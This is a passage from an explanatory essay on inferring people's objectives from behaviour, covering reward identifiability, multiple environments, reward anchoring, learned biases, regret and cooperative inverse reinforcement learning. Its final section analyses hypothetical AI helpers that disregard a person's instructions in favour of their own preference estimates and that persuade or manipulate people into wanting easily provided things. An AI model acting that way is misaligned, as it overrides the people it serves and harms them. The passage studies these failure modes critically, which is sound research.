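Rawat and Rust report a more encouraging result by Zhuang and colleagues (2024), whose inferred reward functions guided automated vehicles well in situations that were not in the training data. This shows that the rewards are useful for driving, but not that they are what human drivers care about, which is harder to show. Matching human performance doesn't show this either. In a 2021 study by Remonda and colleagues, artificial racing drivers rewarded for fast laps matched the speed of human drivers but handled the car in fundamentally different ways. Someone comparing only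 lap times might have concluded that the human drivers cared only about speed.

### Asking people

Asking people could help when all the candidate objectives predict the same behaviour. In the island example, we could ask drivers whether they dislike crossing the bridge, without waiting for a tunnel. A yes would be evidence for the second objective, if the drivers understand their own motives and answer honestly.

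But answers and choices can disagree. In 2005, the economists David Brownstone and Kenneth Small compared the two for commuters in southern California who could pay a toll to avoid traffic. The commuters' choices implied that they valued an hour saved at $20 to $40, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much.

One possible explanation is that people stuck in traffic overestimate the delay. Suppose a driver pays $5 to save 10 minutes but believes the toll lane saves 20. An analyst who knows the true saving infers a value of $30 an hour. If a questionnaire offers the same driver a 20-minute saving, the driver would again pay $5, which implies only $15 an hour. The driver has the same objective both times, and the estimates differ only because the analyst assumed the driver knows how long the delay is.

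## What evidence or assumptions narrow the set of possible objectives?

Once we know a person's policy, watching the same behaviour for longer won't narrow the set of possible objectives. We need either a different kind of behaviour or an assumption that rules some objectives out. Even for a rational person, we have to separate immediate rewards from later ones, which we can often do by observing the person in another environment or by fixing some of the rewards in advance. Separating what people want from the mistakes they make takes stronger assumptions. Some researchers prefer to build systems that can help a person well without fully identifying the person's objectives.

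### Watching people in a second environment

No experiment can reveal the scale of a perfectly rational person's rewards, or a constant added to all of them. Amin and Singh treat this ambiguity as a matter of units and remove it by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

If rewards depend only on the state, an observer who can set the transition probabilities at will provably needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to learn all that behaviour can reveal about them. A series of gambles shows why. Suppose we want to place a café on a scale from a person's least favourite lunch spot (0) to their favourite (1). We offer them either the café for certain or a coin toss between the other two. If they choose the café, it is worth at least 0.5, so we next offer a gamble with a 75% chance of the favourite. Each choice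 halves the range, so ten choices place the café to within a thousandth. But no number of experiments can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything and would have accepted any of these offers.

Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also show that an observer limited to a fixed list of environments can do nearly as well as the best possible plan by picking the most informative environment each time.

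Cao and colleagues prove that, if a person follows the softmax model, observing them in two environments can be enough to determine their reward up to a constant. In the two-room example, the person gets 1 for ending up in room 2. Giving room 2 a potential of 1 produces another reward function that fits their behaviour equally well: 0 for staying in room 1, 1.9 for leaving it, 0.9 for staying in room 2 and −1 for leaving it. If we swap what the buttons in room 1 do, but each button keeps its reward, the two reward functions predict different behaviour, so observing the person in both environments can tell them apart.

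| Environment | "Move" in room 1, original rewards | "Move" in room 1, shaped rewards | "Stay" in room 2, original rewards | "Stay" in room 2, shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| After the swap | 73.1% | 98.2% | 73.1% | 45.5% |
| Buttons in room 1 misfire 1% of the time | 73.1% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

After a full swap, about a dozen presses in room 2 would usually show which reward function is wrong.

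We can also prove that no other reward function survives, apart from adding a constant. A reward function that fits the behaviour in both environments must differ from the true one by a shaping under the old transitions *p* and also by a shaping under the new transitions *p̃*. If *w* and *w̃* are the state values that produce these differences, then for every state and action

$$w(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

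Nothing changed in room 2, so its two equations imply that *w* and *w̃* are the same. The equation for "stay" in room 1 is then *w*(1) − 0.9*w*(1) = *w*(1) − 0.9*w*(2), so *w*(1) = *w*(2). A shaping with equal values in both rooms only adds a constant. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations have only solutions of this kind.

The proof assumes that we know the choice probabilities exactly. If the buttons in room 1 misfire only 1% of the time, the environments are still value-distinguishing, but the two reward functions' predictions differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. We would need about 100,000 presses in room 1 to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't cause large errors in the reward. *Inferring Transferable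 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour on the same difficulty. A reward learned in one environment transfers only to environments where behaviour depends on much the same parts of the reward.

We may not need to know the whole reward, however. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof by Rolland and colleagues that observations from several environments can guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown. The environments' transition tables must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we observe commuters in two towns where weekly bus passes work the same way. We may not learn how much of a pass's appeal comes from convenience and how much from later savings, but this won't affect our forecasts for a third town with the same kind of pass.

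Comparing people who differ in patience, rather than in environment, can also narrow the set of possible objectives. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers two people with the same rewards but different, known discount factors. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify the discount factors as well as the rewards.

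A deadline can have a similar effect within a single environment. With one press left, a person in the two rooms has no future to consider. They would still press the better button 73% of the time under the original rewards, but 87% of the time under the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the person can reach every state and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. We must also know what the person receives at the end and that their rewards don't change as the deadline approaches.

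All these results assume that the person keeps the same objective and understands the new environment. Someone who hasn't noticed that the buttons have changed will press them as before, and we would infer the wrong reward. A commuter's objective may also change after a move to another town, for example if they make friends on the slow bus. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if we don't know the planner, new environments need not reveal it.

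### Choosing where to look

Changing an environment often takes much less time and effort than observing a skilled person in it. For example, a driving simulator can change the road conditions in seconds, but someone still has to drive. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing which environment from a fixed list to observe the person in next.

We can see what makes a choice informative from the commuter. In the softmax model with σ at £1, the information that one trip gives about the value of a minute is

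$$(\text{extra minutes})^2\times q\,(1-q)$$

where *q* is the probability of taking the slow route. The original choice involved ten extra minutes, and the commuter took the slow route 80% of the time, so each trip gives 100 × 0.16 = 16 units. If we offer a route that is 20 minutes slower and £1.22 cheaper, someone who values a minute at 6.1p is equally likely to choose either. Each trip then gives 400 × 0.25 = 100 units, or as much as six of the original trips.

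But we need a rough estimate to design that offer. If we had wrongly guessed 30p a minute, we would have made the slow route £6 cheaper, and the commuter would have taken it 99% of the time, so each trip would have given only about 3 units. Villin and colleagues' method avoids this problem by first observing behaviour in each environment in turn. Once the estimate is reliable enough, it picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

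In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They also prove that its worst shortfall across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, however long the list is. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's noise level is known. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as assumed, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour.

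Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to use a learned reward where there are no demonstrations, such as on city streets after training on a closed test track. The simplest method estimates the reward from the test track and treats it as correct when planning for the city. Any error in solving the test-track equations then causes a proportional error in the city plan. Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both places together, which removes this proportional effect when errors are small, although other sampling errors remain. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their theory.

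With unlimited data, both methods would give the same answer, but that answer would still depend on a *normalisation*, which picks one reward function from all those that fit the test-track behaviour. If the analyst picks the wrong one, the resulting policy could drive badly in the city even if the chosen reward is estimated very precisely.

### Fixing one reward in each state

A softmax policy leaves one free number per state, so knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough to recover the others. Call this anchor action *a₀*. We know its reward, its probability and where it leads, so the values of the states must satisfy

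$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')-\sigma\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$$

This gives one linear equation per state, and there is only one solution when β is below 1. We can then calculate every other reward:

$$r(s,a)=V(s)+\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Lee and colleagues assume that a reader of serial fiction who quits gets zero utility then and afterwards. This makes the calculation especially short, since the value of having the option to continue is −σ log π(quit).

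Suppose that 10% of readers quit before chapter 1 and 20% of the rest quit before chapter 2. If σ is £1 and the discount factor is 0.9 per chapter, the story is worth £2.30 to a reader about to start chapter 1 and £1.61 to one about to start chapter 2. Reading chapter 1 is therefore worth 2.30 + log 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.61, or about 75p.

Now suppose chapter 1 ends on a cliffhanger, and quitting before chapter 2 frustrates the reader as much as losing £1 would. The story is then worth only 61p at that point, and reading chapter 1 is worth £1.65. By assuming that quitting causes no frustration, we undervalued chapter 1 by 90p and overvalued chapter 2 by £1, because we mistook readers' reluctance to quit for enjoyment of the next chapter.

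Both sets of rewards match the recorded behaviour exactly. But suppose the platform now offers chapter 1 as a complete story. The assumption of zero predicts that 68% of readers will read it, but 84% will.

Hao and colleagues let the analyst anchor the rewards by fixing the average reward of any chosen policy in each state, instead of the reward of a single action. For example, the analyst can assume that the rewards in each state add up to zero. This assumption is convenient, but we would rarely have independent evidence for it. An action with a known payment is a better anchor, provided the payment is the only thing about the action that the person cares about.

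Analysts can also restrict the formula for the reward, as we did when we assumed that the commuter cares only about money and minutes. Rawat and Rust point out that the formula must have fewer unknown parameters than the policy has independent probabilities. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that certain restrictions on rewards can even identify the discount factor, if people's expectations match the true transition probabilities. As before, a false restriction gives a wrong answer, although we would at least detect a problem if no parameters could fit the behaviour.

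### Learning the person's mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know the planner. We could instead try to learn it from tasks where we already know what the person wants.

Suppose we pay the commuter to choose routes on a screen and deduct 10p for every minute. The commuter chooses as if a minute cost only 5p, so we conclude that they count only half of any delay. If their real trips imply that a minute is worth 6.1p, we would correct this to 12.2p. The correction works if the commuter makes the same mistake on the way to work. If they underestimate delays only on the screen, 6.1p was right and the corrected figure is twice what it should be.

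Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested a general version of this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a *differentiable planner*, which a computer can adjust in small steps until its behaviour matches the person's, instead of naming a bias in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions behind this work, citing an anonymous early version. One is that the computer can learn the planner from examples where the reward is known. The other is that the person is close to noisily rational, so the planner starts as noisily rational and adapts to the person's behaviour.

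Learning the planner could lead to better inferences about the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates an exact one, and this approximation worsened the inferences far more than learning the bias improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, the best approach would combine learning from data with what we already know about human biases. The size of the loss reflects the particular planner they used in 2019, and with a more accurate one, the gain from learning the bias could outweigh it.

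Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about their objectives. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the nearby rewards are, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows an observer which one is larger.

Kőszegi and Rabin's bets and tasks with known rewards both depend on the assumption that people want the money on offer. Behaviour can't confirm this assumption, or the assumption that people are close to rational.

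We may also be able to make people fit the model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests in human studies whether people can be led to express their preferences more in line with the model an algorithm assumes. For example, we might ask someone comparing two clips of a delivery robot to judge the quality of its decisions, so that a model based on regret describes their answers better. This removes a mismatch without requiring a better model of people, but only if the instructions change how people report their preferences and not what they prefer.

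### Would a complete map of the brain be enough?

Looking inside a system can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 22°C. It may have a target of 22°C and an accurate sensor, or a target of 20°C and a sensor that reads two degrees too low. We can tell which by opening it and checking the sensor against a good thermometer. Similarly, brain measurements might show whether a commuter underestimates a delay or doesn't mind it.

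We can work out a thermostat's objective from its parts because we know which part is the sensor and which is the dial. The parts of a brain have no labels, as we saw with Alice's poker strategy, so even a complete map of the brain would not show which parts represent beliefs and which represent preferences.

We could also assume that beliefs respond quickly to new information and preferences change slowly. This assumption suits a thermostat, whose sensor reading changes with the room while the dial stays where it is. Hunger is a less clear case. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, asks whether a hungry person has a preference for eating that comes and goes or a permanent preference for eating when hungry, and both descriptions could fit the same brain.

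We interpret other people easily, and Armstrong accepts that it might work to find the part of the brain that does this and copy its method. But that part could be so entangled with the rest of the brain that we would already need to understand people's interpretations to find it.

Observing a person's brain could rule out many explanations that their behaviour alone can't, including some that involve false beliefs. We would then need fewer assumptions about what counts as a preference, but probably still some.

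### Treating regret as a sign of error

Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret contain true information about what a person wants. In his example, a person has a 50% chance each of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy with the sword but would say they were unhappy with the iPhone.

Let α be how much more the person likes the sword than the iPhone. Let *x* be how much they gain from saying that they are happy instead of unhappy after getting the sword, and *y* the same after getting the iPhone. If the person is rational, their words imply

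$$x\ge 0,\qquad y\le 0$$

but α could be anything, because the person didn't choose the gift and might enjoy saying these words for some other reason. If the person always does the opposite of what they want, both signs are reversed and α is still unknown. The assumption about regret adds α ≥ 0 in both cases, so we conclude that the person prefers the sword.

The assumption doesn't tell us whether the person is rational. Someone who wanted the sword and wanted to lie about it, but always did the opposite of what they wanted, would tell the truth by mistake. Armstrong would therefore let the person affect which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. They might still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that explanation is more complicated and becomes harder to defend as we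 repeat the experiment in different forms. A preference for simplicity can't separate wants from mistakes by itself, but it becomes useful once we make the assumption.

However, people don't always mean the regret they express, just as they may warmly thank a beloved relative for a present they dislike. A reader of the essay mentions that someone might regret every choice they make, in which case we could learn nothing from their regret. To use the assumption well, we need to know when it applies, but a complicated list of exceptions would again make simplicity less useful. Armstrong suggests asking people whether the regret they expressed in a given situation was genuine, but this further assumes that they answer correctly. We would also need to balance regret against other evidence, because a helper that aimed only to prevent regret might keep people from trying anything new.

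Regret can be about an outcome or about a decision, and the difference matters. A commuter who says "I wish the bus hadn't broken down" regrets an outcome and may have made a good choice, while one who says "I knew I should have taken the direct bus" regrets the decision. A companion essay, also called *Normative assumptions*, treats regret about decisions as a reason why we see ourselves as partly irrational.

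### How many assumptions, and whose?

Armstrong's 2020 article describes an optimistic scenario in which a few examples of biases and preferences are enough to teach a machine the difference between them. The machine could then interpret everything people have written about their motives, including psychology papers and novels. Without those examples, it could predict what people write but would have no basis for treating their words as evidence about what they want.

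In his pessimistic scenario, a few examples aren't enough, because some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. He thinks *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, is formally very close to a matter of taste. A machine could then classify all our examples correctly and still misclassify new ones. Making it more intelligent would not help, because the categories would be unclear.

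Sammy Martin, commenting on the article, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of examples we need, but it also assumes that approving and acting express the same preference. Someone who approves of cycling to work but drives may just be repeating what their friends think.

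A more basic objection is that these assumptions bring in the analyst's own values. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes every day and says every evening that they wish they hadn't. Even if two analysts agree about everything the smoker does and says, the one who trusts regret will recommend help with quitting, and the one who trusts purchases will recommend a cheaper shop.

Armstrong accepts much of this. He describes normative assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward, and says we can judge them only by whether we think the definition they give is a good one. This fits his view in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that preferences are an interpretation. A reader objected that the essay on regret takes this view for granted, since someone who believes in objective values could use the same assumptions as evidence about those values.

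The objection is serious when analysts disagree, but some assumptions are less arbitrary than others. Almost everyone regards anchoring as a mistake, including the people who make it. We could ask the smoker which of the two analysts they agree with, so that the judgement is at least partly their own. This doesn't completely solve the problem because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. An analyst can still report which assumption they used and whether another reasonable one would lead to different advice.

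### Acting without knowing

A helper doesn't always need to know the person's exact objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the coffee robot to illustrate *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In this framework, the person and the helper play a game with a shared payoff, the person's reward, which only the person knows. The helper's best policy can therefore include waiting, asking a question or accepting a correction.

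We can calculate when a question is worthwhile. If *u*(*a*, *v*) is the value of action *a* to someone who values a minute at *v*, a truthful answer is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a u(a,v)\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_v\big[u(a,v)\big]$$

to the helper. This is the expected value of choosing after learning *v*, minus that of choosing now.

Suppose the helper must book a route for the commuter, and the slow route is now £1 cheaper but takes 10 minutes longer. Under the earlier Bayesian probabilities for the value of a minute, the fast route is the better guess after one recorded trip. But there is a 37% chance that a minute is worth nothing and the commuter would gain £1 from the slow route, so asking the commuter first is worth up to 37p of their time. After ten trips, the slow route is the better guess, and asking is worth only about 8p.

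The same reasoning supports deference. If the commuter cancels a booking, that is evidence that the booking was bad, so an uncertain helper should usually accept the cancellation. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences should not obey every order. A helper that gives its own estimate of those preferences more weight than the person's instructions has a reason to ignore the instructions.

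This is dangerous if the helper's model of the person is false. Suppose the commuter values a minute at 20p but believes the slow route takes 5 minutes longer, when it actually takes 10 minutes longer. If the slow route saves £2, they will take it on about 73% of mornings. A helper that assumes the commuter knows the true delay will infer that they value a minute at 10p. If the helper started with equal probabilities for 0p, 10p, 20p and 30p, then after 100 such mornings it will give the true value of 20p a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

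If the saving then falls to £1.50, the helper books the slow route because it expects the commuter to be 50p better off, but the commuter is 50p worse off each time. The helper calculates that asking a question is worth less than a thousandth of a penny, so it doesn't ask, and watching for longer would only make it more confident.

The helper would be more careful if it considered several models. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the commuter values a minute at 20p and underestimates the delay, and a 90% probability that they value it at 10p and know the delay. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing more trips never changes these probabilities, and asking a question remains worth about 5p a trip. The helper needs to tell the commuter how long the slow route takes before asking which route they prefer, because otherwise the answer will reflect the same false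 belief.

This protects only against mistakes that the designer included in the model. Uncertainty also doesn't always make a helper cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a helper that can change what people want, for example through manipulative advertising. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever people want after being persuaded counts as their true objective. Persuading someone to want something very easy to provide might have a value of 500 if the new wish counts and −2 if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 2, or about 3, so the helper would go ahead despite assigning a 99% probability to harming the person.

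Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides a person's objective when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, a helper that leaves people to make their own mistakes can also override their objective. They note that their framework doesn't yet include self-determination, which we would need to distinguish respect for a person's choices from neglect.
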